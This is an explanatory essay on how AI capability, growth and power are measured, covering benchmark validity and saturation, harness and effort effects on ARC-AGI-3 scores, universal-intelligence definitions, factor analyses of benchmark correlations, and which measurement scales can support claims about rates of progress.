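# How Fast AI Capability Grows and How Powerful AI Is as a Technology

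## What capability, growth and power mean

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do on a specified kind of task, given specified tools, time and cost. Growth is how much capability changes from one generation of systems to the next. The power of AI as a technology is how much people and machines can change the world by using it, which also depends on its price, how much of it there is and what they combine it with. Public discussion often confuses these. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or that its progress is accelerating are about growth, while the claim that AI is the most powerful technology yet is about power. Evidence for one kind of claim may not support the other.

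Most measurements in this debate come from tests of language models and the products companies build on them, so it helps to know roughly how these models and products work.

### Models, training and agents

A model is software whose behaviour comes from a very long list of numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, a neural network, as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. Data enters at the first layer, and each later layer turns it into something more abstract. In an image model, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little, and it repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

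Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they expose it to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any task. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a person or an automatic check scores the model's attempts and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The check can be automatic in mathematics and programming because answers are right or wrong and programs pass or fail their tests. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier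 improvements came mostly from larger models and more data.

The models that use extra computing at the moment of use are mainly reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained away the fact that sugar is white. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on the coffee bean. The steps cost money, and users can usually adjust how many the model takes through an effort setting, so a reasoning model has no single level of performance.

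An agent is a model that other software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, act, look at the result and act again. The software gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer to work on. Engineers call this software scaffolding or, when they are running tests, a harness. The public nearly always uses models combined with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters.

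### From a score to a capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, the task is a set of grade-school math word problems, the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is the percentage of answers that match, which is only indirect evidence of the capability, the reasoning itself.

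Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, means how well the score supports claims about the capability. It can fail in mundane ways. The AIME, a school mathematics competition often used to test AI, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle. Bean and colleagues point out that good results on such questions would not predict results on larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a lead of a point or two is hard to interpret. Even so, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as though they were general capabilities.

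A score can also level off while capability rises. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to computer science and law, was for years the standard measure of language models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest test-taker cannot score much above 93%. The leading models were already close to that limit, which researchers call saturation. METR, a research group, times human programmers on software tasks and then gives models the same tasks. Over roughly the same period, it found that the length of task a model could complete, measured in human working time, rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3 hours for GPT-5. Broad factual knowledge and programming are different abilities, so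 METR's result does not prove that models' knowledge kept growing. It does show that the levelling off of MMLU scores is not evidence that AI had stopped improving.

### Level, rate and power

The rate at which AI improves is separate from its level of capability. Around 2020 language models were improving fast, but from such a low level that they had little effect on the world. Lee gives GPT-2's score on MMLU as 32.4%, where random guessing yields 25%, and GPT-3's as 43.9%. The margin over guessing rose from 7.4 points to 18.9 in one generation of models, though a ten-point step may not mean the same gain everywhere on the scale. Yet GPT-2 could manage only software tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in late 2022, tasks of about 30 seconds. Handing over tasks that short saves a programmer almost no time. When ChatGPT launched,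 according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems still could not reliably write working software from a simple prompt or pass professional licensing exams. Three years later, almost a billion people were using such systems.

The electric motor is in the opposite position. The European Commission's *Electric Motors and variable speed drives* counts 380 million motors under the European Union's efficiency rules in 2020. They used 1,326 terawatt-hours a year, or 56% of the Union's final electricity consumption. Electricity use is a crude measure of how powerful a technology is, because it shows how much people use motors and not how much they would lose without them. But a technology that uses more than half of the Union's electricity has clearly changed a great deal.

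Motors improve slowly. According to the standards publisher iTeh, the European Union's 2019 rules are expected to save 10 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, which is under 1% of the energy motors use. That use is also growing slowly. The text of the rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2019) gives 1,425 terawatt-hours for 2015 and a projection of about 1,500 for 2030, an increase of about 5% in fifteen years. Motors can also improve in ways these rules don't capture, such as becoming lighter, cheaper or easier to control. But a motor can never deliver more energy than it takes in, so its efficiency can't double repeatedly in the way people report for AI.

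A technology can improve faster than any before it and still matter less than the motor, and it can remain enormously important after it stops improving. Acceleration is a separate quantity, the change in the rate of improvement. A steady exponential rise in capability already counts as very fast growth, even if its doubling time stays the same.

Power can also grow while peak capability barely improves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two models from November 2026. On a coding benchmark with both models at maximum effort, Sol scored within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Sol doesn't raise the best available score on that benchmark, but it lets a customer with a fixed budget get about five times as much work done at nearly the same standard.

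Alberto argued in *GPT-6 Astra*, a newsletter post on the previous Astra model, that test scores had become so extreme that real-world impact was the only valid measure left, and wondered whether the model would raise world output by 5% or 10% within the year. That is the right question to ask about power, but impact would have been a badly misleading measure of how good a model was in 2020, when GPT-3 had almost no effect on world output even though it was the direct forerunner of systems with close to a billion users.

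### The conditions behind a score

A claim about capability is incomplete unless it states the tools the system had, the number of attempts, the budget and the software around the model. These conditions can matter more than the difference between one model and the next, and the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually clear example.

In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game responds, and then plan a way through. Humans can solve all of the games. The news site The Decoder reported at the launch that every leading AI model scored below 1%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, in a run that cost $4,100. Another run of the same model scored 70.3% and cost $24,200. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz,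 2026) quotes both scores, which come from ARC Prize, along with the costs.

The difference lies in the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features designed by the model's maker. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. The adapter's result was both better and cheaper. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's analysis of the preceding model, reports that runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text by which companies bill) on the games that the model solved under both harnesses.

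The Decoder reported that OpenAI had argued, about an earlier model, that no benchmark measures a model apart from the technical setup around it. That is correct, and the 100% score is the relevant one for a customer who wants to know what the product can do. ARC Prize replied that a shared interface is the only fair way to compare companies, and its staff believe that a future AI with fully human-like generality ought to solve the games on the standard harness too. The two scores measure different things, so a growth rate calculated from one of each is misleading. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6, from July 2026, at 7.78% and GPT-6, from September, at 99.95% in the same column, a rise of 92 points in two months. But GPT-5.6 earned its score on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which makes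 the rise about 55 points, still startling but much smaller.

The effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no reasoning effort. ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, so the differences within that range may be noise.

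When a model uses tools, its score reflects the tools as well as the model. In another experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, and in a maze game the model wrote its own programs for navigation, combat and predicting where the guards would move. The people who set the human baseline had no such help, and ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools jointly. Sometimes a high score is due in large part to engineers' work. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using software that people had built by hand for one known game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

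The number of attempts matters just as much. According to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy per attempt could be as low as 62.5%, if it failed the remaining questions every time, or as high as 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times in five. Its share of questions right at least once could be as high as 100%. An employer who cannot check the answers cares about the share it gets right every time, while a mathematician who can check a proof by machine may need only one success.

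Even a simple ranking of models is harder to interpret when their budgets differ. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, while costing about 5% as much per task. IBTimes UK adds that the two models ran at different effort settings, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

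A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, under any harness, measures performance in small closed worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove human-like general intelligence, and it maintained that position when GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated it.

Using scores like these to describe AI as a whole requires first settling whether systems that are good at such different things can share one scale. If they can, the next questions are what the main scales measure and whether growth on them has accelerated or only continued. The hardest question is what that growth implies about how much AI can change in the world.

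## Whether one number can stand for general capability

Suppose system A scores 90 on one skill and 40 on another, and system B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A averages 65 and B 62.5, so A ranks higher. With weights of 0.4 for the first skill and 0.6 for the second, A averages 60 and B 63, so B ranks higher. B leads whenever the first skill's weight is below about 0.45, and the four scores alone can't determine what that weight should be.

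Real models cross over in this way too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave models 200 puzzles in which they had to infer the rule behind a grid of symbols and fill the empty cell. When the models chose from eight options, Grok 4 Fast got 69.0% and GPT-5 got 54.0%. When they had to write the answer, Grok 4 Fast fell to 55.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. The second gap is small enough to be chance, but changing only the answer format removed Grok's clear lead.

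A system that scores 95 and 70 ranks above A and B however the skills are weighted, because it beats both of them at both skills. When neither of two systems is better at both skills, someone has to choose the weights. Some researchers have tried to derive the weights from a definition of intelligence. Others hope that skills rise together so closely that the weights hardly matter.

### Fixing the weights by definition

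*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gives the most ambitious definition. It starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time, which wins half the rounds on average, but if they are biased, a good player has to notice the bias and adjust.

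Legg and Hutter then add up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. μ is one of those environments, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

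The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula gives the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that favours agents that would continue the series with 10.

The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. But nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes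 even a practical test hard to build.

The more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on an idealised computer called a reference machine, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this can still change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple.

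Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the score. In some environments, the agent's first action decides everything: one action brings the maximum reward ever after, and the other brings none. If the reference machine gives such an environment a program so short that the environment carries 99.9% of the weight, any agent that happens to open with the lucky action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is. With a similar construction, they proved that any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, will score as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine. This takes only a small change to the machine, since adding about ten bits to the program of every ordinary environment cuts each one's weight to a thousandth.

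Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural. A natural one might well rank today's models much as most people would, but nobody has found a principled way to tell the two kinds apart. Requiring the machine to be easy to imitate on an ordinary computer doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to pick the ordinary computer. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also proved that no agent beats another in every environment a computer could simulate, because for every agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. So the easy case, in which one system is better at everything, exists only because people compare systems on a limited set of tasks.

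Even agreement on a machine would not satisfy everyone. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging agents in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzle benchmark, objected in 2019 to treating skill as intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data without the system gaining any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems reach 80% on an unfamiliar game, one after ten practice rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled at it, but the first is far more intelligent in this sense.

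Chollet's definition explains why the ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, but a single score would still depend on how different skills are weighted. A system may learn games quickly and languages slowly, so someone has to decide which new skills count and how to allow for what the system already knew. Customers who need their accounts done also hardly care how the system acquired its skill.

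In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. They score systems in ten cognitive domains, taken from a theory of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Scoring a fixed list of domains makes it harder to ignore a weakness. Combining the ten scores into one total still requires weights, and giving each domain a tenth is as much a choice as the earlier weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The list also reflects how abilities vary among people, and AI systems' abilities may not divide up in the same way.

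Some researchers measure intelligence by how well a system predicts text, rather than by a list of skills. This gives a single number directly, but someone still has to choose which text the system should predict.

### What correlated scores show

The choice of weights matters much less when systems that are good at one thing are usually good at the rest, as language models mostly are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. It calculated a rank correlation for each pair, which is 1 when both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories agreed nearly as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI warns that some of these correlations are high because the models were released years apart, and such models differ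 on almost any task.

Statisticians often summarise a table of correlations with its first principal component. They rescale the benchmarks so that scores are equally spread out on each, then find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The component's share of the variance is the fraction of the differences between models that this sum captures. For twelve benchmarks, the share would range from about a twelfth, or 8%, if they were unrelated to 100% if they agreed perfectly. If every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation r, between 0 and 1, the share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

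*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks. For that correlation, the formula gives a first component holding 81% of the variance, and the actual figure was 79.4%. A large first component is therefore the same fact as the high correlations in another form, not extra evidence.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method. It separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one, so the percentages it reports are usually percentages of the shared variation only. Psychologists developed it for human test-takers, and Aviya Maimon and colleagues note in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) that the analogy between people and models is mathematical rather than cognitive.

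Recent studies all find one large component or factor. Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The share held by the largest component or factor ranges from 90% in Krakauer's data to about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The table also includes Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

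| Study | Systems | Tests | Share of variance in the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations (a model at one effort setting) | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | 72% of common variance |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half |

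For comparison, Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as typical of human mental tests. The percentage depends heavily on which tests and test-takers are included, so a higher figure for models doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems, whereas Epoch AI's also include video, computer use and a factory-building game, which probably partly explains why its figure is so much lower. The choice of benchmarks also affects the component's weights, which reflect whatever the benchmarks have most in common, so a collection with six coding tests and one vision test produces a "general" score that is mostly about coding.

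Benchmarks agree partly because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. Models that were good for their date on one benchmark still tended to be good for their date on the others, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Zhu made a similar correction, and the largest factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the size of that drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop at all.

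Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. But the later figure comes from only four models, too few to show a trend. Correlations also tend to shrink when test-takers are close in ability, as recent leading models are. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the share stayed above 90%.

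### More than one dimension

Epoch AI found a second component in its data, barely distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weight to benchmarks that test tasks done on a computer, and negative weight to those that test video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics problems. The analyst was unsure how to interpret this combination until a colleague recognised it as the pattern of strengths and weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

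Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would correlate. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude component is a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If we live in the contingent world, a general score will keep rising only as long as developers can afford to keep improving every ability.

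It is hard to say how many dimensions the scores have. Zhu notes that one earlier analysis, of 29 models on 27 tasks, found three factors, while Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Part of the difference arises because the teams used different rules to decide how many factors to keep.

Kearns's thesis shows how much can depend on such technical choices. It uses public leaderboard scores for models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model", which lets the number of weights in a language model directly influence its abilities and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, flat near guessing level and near 100%. The structured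 model gave three large factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance.

Kearns's own comparison doesn't support his conclusion that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. A version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size splits almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to make the difference. But the curve doesn't always have this effect. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to newer models, the dominant factor grew from 74.5% to 91.8%. The structured model predicted scores on held-out subtasks somewhat better than a method based on principal components, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

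### Humans and models on one axis

All these correlations are between AI models, and a statistical model from August 2026 shows that they don't carry over to people. It extends the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a single scale based on their results on many benchmarks. The extension gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one, and the test-takers include nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark weights the four abilities differently, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model works through) and legacy question answering (older, largely saturated tests).

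On the science axis, the best AI models scored above every group of humans. On one chemistry knowledge test, for example, the top model scored 81% and human experts in the field scored 43%. The researchers attributed this more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science. Human experts were still ahead on the puzzle axis, but they may have lost that lead since, because GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the ARC-AGI-3 games a month later.

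The version with four axes predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one, but the four axes are not a discovery about how AI works inside. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker. Repeated runs of the fit gave different results until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently.

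An invented example shows why a single axis fails. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 85 on a science exam and 10, 25 and 50 on visual puzzles. Both tests rank the models in the same order, and the puzzles look harder. Now add a person who scores 25 on the exam and 95 on the puzzles. The person scores below the weakest model on the exam but above the strongest on the puzzles, so no single position on the axis fits both results. The axis worked for the models only because they had similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. This similarity is unsurprising because, as Krakauer points out, developers train the models on overlapping collections of internet text.

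Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A system is jagged relative to another test-taker when it is clearly better at some tasks and clearly worse at others, so no single number can express the comparison. Because jaggedness is always relative, the person in the example is just as jagged compared with the three models as the models are compared with the person.

The same reversal can occur within a single task. In one test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, the player opens boxes to find tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer hold one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The AI models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on a hard version that showed the boxes as a picture. GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the picture, although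 the text contained no new information. These were mostly models from 2025, and newer ones may read pictures better. A person and a model with the same total on such a task may still have very different weaknesses, so an employer who relied on the total would not know which mistakes to expect.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

A more radical view is that general capability is not a quantity, so no number can measure it. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus argues this, drawing on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell. Length is a quantity because lengths add up: two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank. Nationality lacks this additive structure, and numbering the countries would not make it a quantity. Research has to establish whether an attribute has the structure, and Michell accused psychologists of building tests without doing that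 research.

Even a reliable ranking doesn't show how far apart the ranked items are. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which one scratches which. Topaz, corundum and diamond are at 8, 9 and 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

The usual argument for treating intelligence as a quantity is that test scores correlate. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and inferred a general intelligence, which psychologists call g. But in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues produced the same pattern without g, using a mathematical model in which separate abilities help one another develop. In AI, the pattern could arise even more simply if companies spend money on every ability at once.

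Together with the earlier results, this makes a strong case against using one number for general capability. Because capabilities are jagged, people sometimes cannot say which of two systems is more capable. Where they can, the ranking doesn't show how much more capable one is. The correlations that seem to reveal a single underlying ability can arise without one. The most careful attempt to define the amount of capability from first principles produced a ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

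Most of this is right, but the number can still be useful, because a summary can help predict things without measuring a single real quantity. A consumer price index, for example, combines many separate prices, yet it is a good guide to how much more a typical household will have to spend. Krakauer draws the same distinction for g, which is well established as a statistical regularity in test scores but remains a hypothesis as a single cause inside the mind. It is therefore consistent to accept the regularity and reject the cause.

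Zhu tested how well a single number predicts scores on benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and multi-step jobs with software tools. Four of the twelve benchmarks are of this kind, and Zhu hid each in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, against 46% for a prediction from release date and model size. Three factors did slightly better, at 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. The average therefore predicted well, even though it may not measure any one thing. However, the eleven always included the other three tests of paid work, so the predictions did not rest on exams alone.

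Statisticians weight a price index by what households buy, and a company choosing an AI model can likewise weight benchmarks by the work it needs done. The resulting ranking may be right for that company but wrong for another with different needs. The company could use it to decide which model to buy, but not to determine which model is more intelligent.

A general score is least helpful for comparing rival models released at about the same time, which is the comparison buyers most want it for. Zhu's largest factor correlates closely with release date, so a ranking of models from different years is largely a ranking by age, and age can't distinguish models that are equally new. The predictions also hold only for systems similar to those in the data. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model can score low on its index and still be very capable in its own domain. Deep Blue, for example,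 would have scored near the bottom of any such index in the year it beat the world chess champion.

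## What kind of scale is needed to speak of rates

Because a ranking doesn't show how far apart models are, it can't show whether AI improved more this year than last. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some measure of capability. Progress looks steady. But if the scores record only the models' order, their squares (1, 4, 9 and 16) record it just as well, and progress seems to accelerate. Their square roots (1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2) also keep the order, but make progress seem to slow down. All three sets of scores describe the same models, so a claim about rates needs a scale that rules out two of them.

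### Better, a bigger jump, twice as good

The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946). *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* responds to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, without resolving its disagreement. Stevens suggested counting any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement, and then asking how much the numbers can change and still serve their purpose.

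| Scale | Everyday examples | Changes that lose no information | Claim about AI it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | finishing places in a race, the Mohs scale of hardness | any that keep the order | "this model is better" |
| Interval | degrees Celsius, calendar dates | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | "this was a bigger jump than last year's" |
| Ratio | length, weight, duration | multiplying by a positive constant | "this model is twice as capable" |

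Temperature shows the difference between interval and ratio scales. A room at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit the same rooms are at 68 and 50 degrees. But if a pan of water warms from 10 to 12 °C in one minute and from 12 to 16 °C in the next, the second rise is twice the first on both scales (2 and 4 degrees Celsius, 3.6 and 7.2 degrees Fahrenheit). An interval scale is therefore enough to show acceleration, but a claim of doubling also needs a true zero. The series 10, 20, 40 doubles at each step, but moving the zero so that every value rises by 100 gives 110, 120, 140, which does not double.

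Even averages can mislead on an ordinal scale. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) compares two groups of three minerals. The first group has Mohs hardnesses of 2, 3 and 4, and the second has three minerals of hardness 3, so both average 3. Renumbering the Mohs levels as 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on keeps their order, but the first group then averages 9.3 and the second 8. An average of benchmark scores can mislead in the same way unless a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on each benchmark.

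### From a score to what people care about

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure puts AI capability on an interval scale. The y-axis is the vertical axis on charts of AI capability over time. Lewis starts from the point just made, that equal distances on this axis must stand for equal differences in capability if we are to say how fast AI is improving or whether it is speeding up.

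A test score is an indirect measure of capability. It reflects what the test measures, such as skill at answering exam questions in mathematics, which in turn reflects what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. If a higher score tends to go with more exam skill, and more exam skill with more mathematical ability, the student with the higher score is probably the better mathematician. But using scores to compare gaps in ability requires both relationships to be very nearly linear. If either is curved, equal steps in the score correspond to unequal steps in ability, even though the order stays the same. Nobody has shown that these relationships are linear for AI, so Lewis concludes that a chart of scores can't show how fast capability grows.

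The same argument applies to people. We wouldn't conclude that a student who scores 6 out of 10 is 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4. Running is one of the exceptions, because someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football is more typical. A stopwatch accurately measures a footballer's running speed, but a player who runs 5% faster isn't 5% better at football. Lewis notes that the greatest players barely outrun ordinary professionals, yet they win and earn many times as much. With a test of ball control, it's doubtful that the scores are even proportional to ball control itself.

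The second translation can also have opposite shapes for different uses. An autopilot that gives the correct command 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent of accuracy. A system that produced a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would be extraordinary, and raising the rate to 2% would matter less than reaching 1%.

A benchmark score depends heavily on which tasks the designers included. Lizka Vaintrob's essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more problems. The score rises by the same amount whether the model has become much better at mathematics or has learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

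Both essays argue that we should not read anything into the slope because nobody has shown that the line is straight. This is a reasonable default that puts the burden of proof on whoever draws the chart, but it does not prove that the line is badly bent. Lewis does give specific reasons to be suspicious of the ECI, METR's time horizons and an apparent acceleration in 2024.

### Floors and ceilings

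Test scores are certain to bend at the ends of the scale, because no score can go below zero or above 100%. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve one in a thousand questions of that type. It will score zero about nine times in ten. A predecessor that could solve one in ten thousand would almost always score zero too, so a tenfold improvement would usually not change the score.

At the other end, the curve flattens as the test saturates, as happened with MMLU. Scores can rise quickly between the floor and the ceiling, so steadily improving models tend to trace an S on almost any fixed test. People who look at only half of the S will report explosive progress if it is the lower half and stalled progress if it is the upper half.

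### Five models and three histories

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can change the apparent rate of progress. Five models come out in sequence, each making half as many errors as the one before. A task consists of separate steps, and a single failure ruins it. If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. The last column gives the number of steps at which that probability falls to one half, log 0.5 / log p.

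| Model | Success on one step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 90% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 60% | 27.4 |
| 5 | 98.75% | 78% | 55.1 |

On single steps, the gains shrink from 10 points to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, so progress appears to be coming to an end. On 20-step tasks, the models go from almost useless to fairly dependable, with the largest gains in the middle. The length of task they can manage doubles with each model, so growth by that measure is exponential.

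All three columns are correct, and each is useful to someone. A programmer who checks the model's work after every step will find model 5 only slightly better than model 4. A manager who wants to hand over 20-step jobs will notice a large improvement from model 2 to model 3. The number of steps is even a ratio scale, because 27 steps are about twice as many as 13.5. But this is a doubling of task length, and the second translation leaves open whether the model's capability doubled too.

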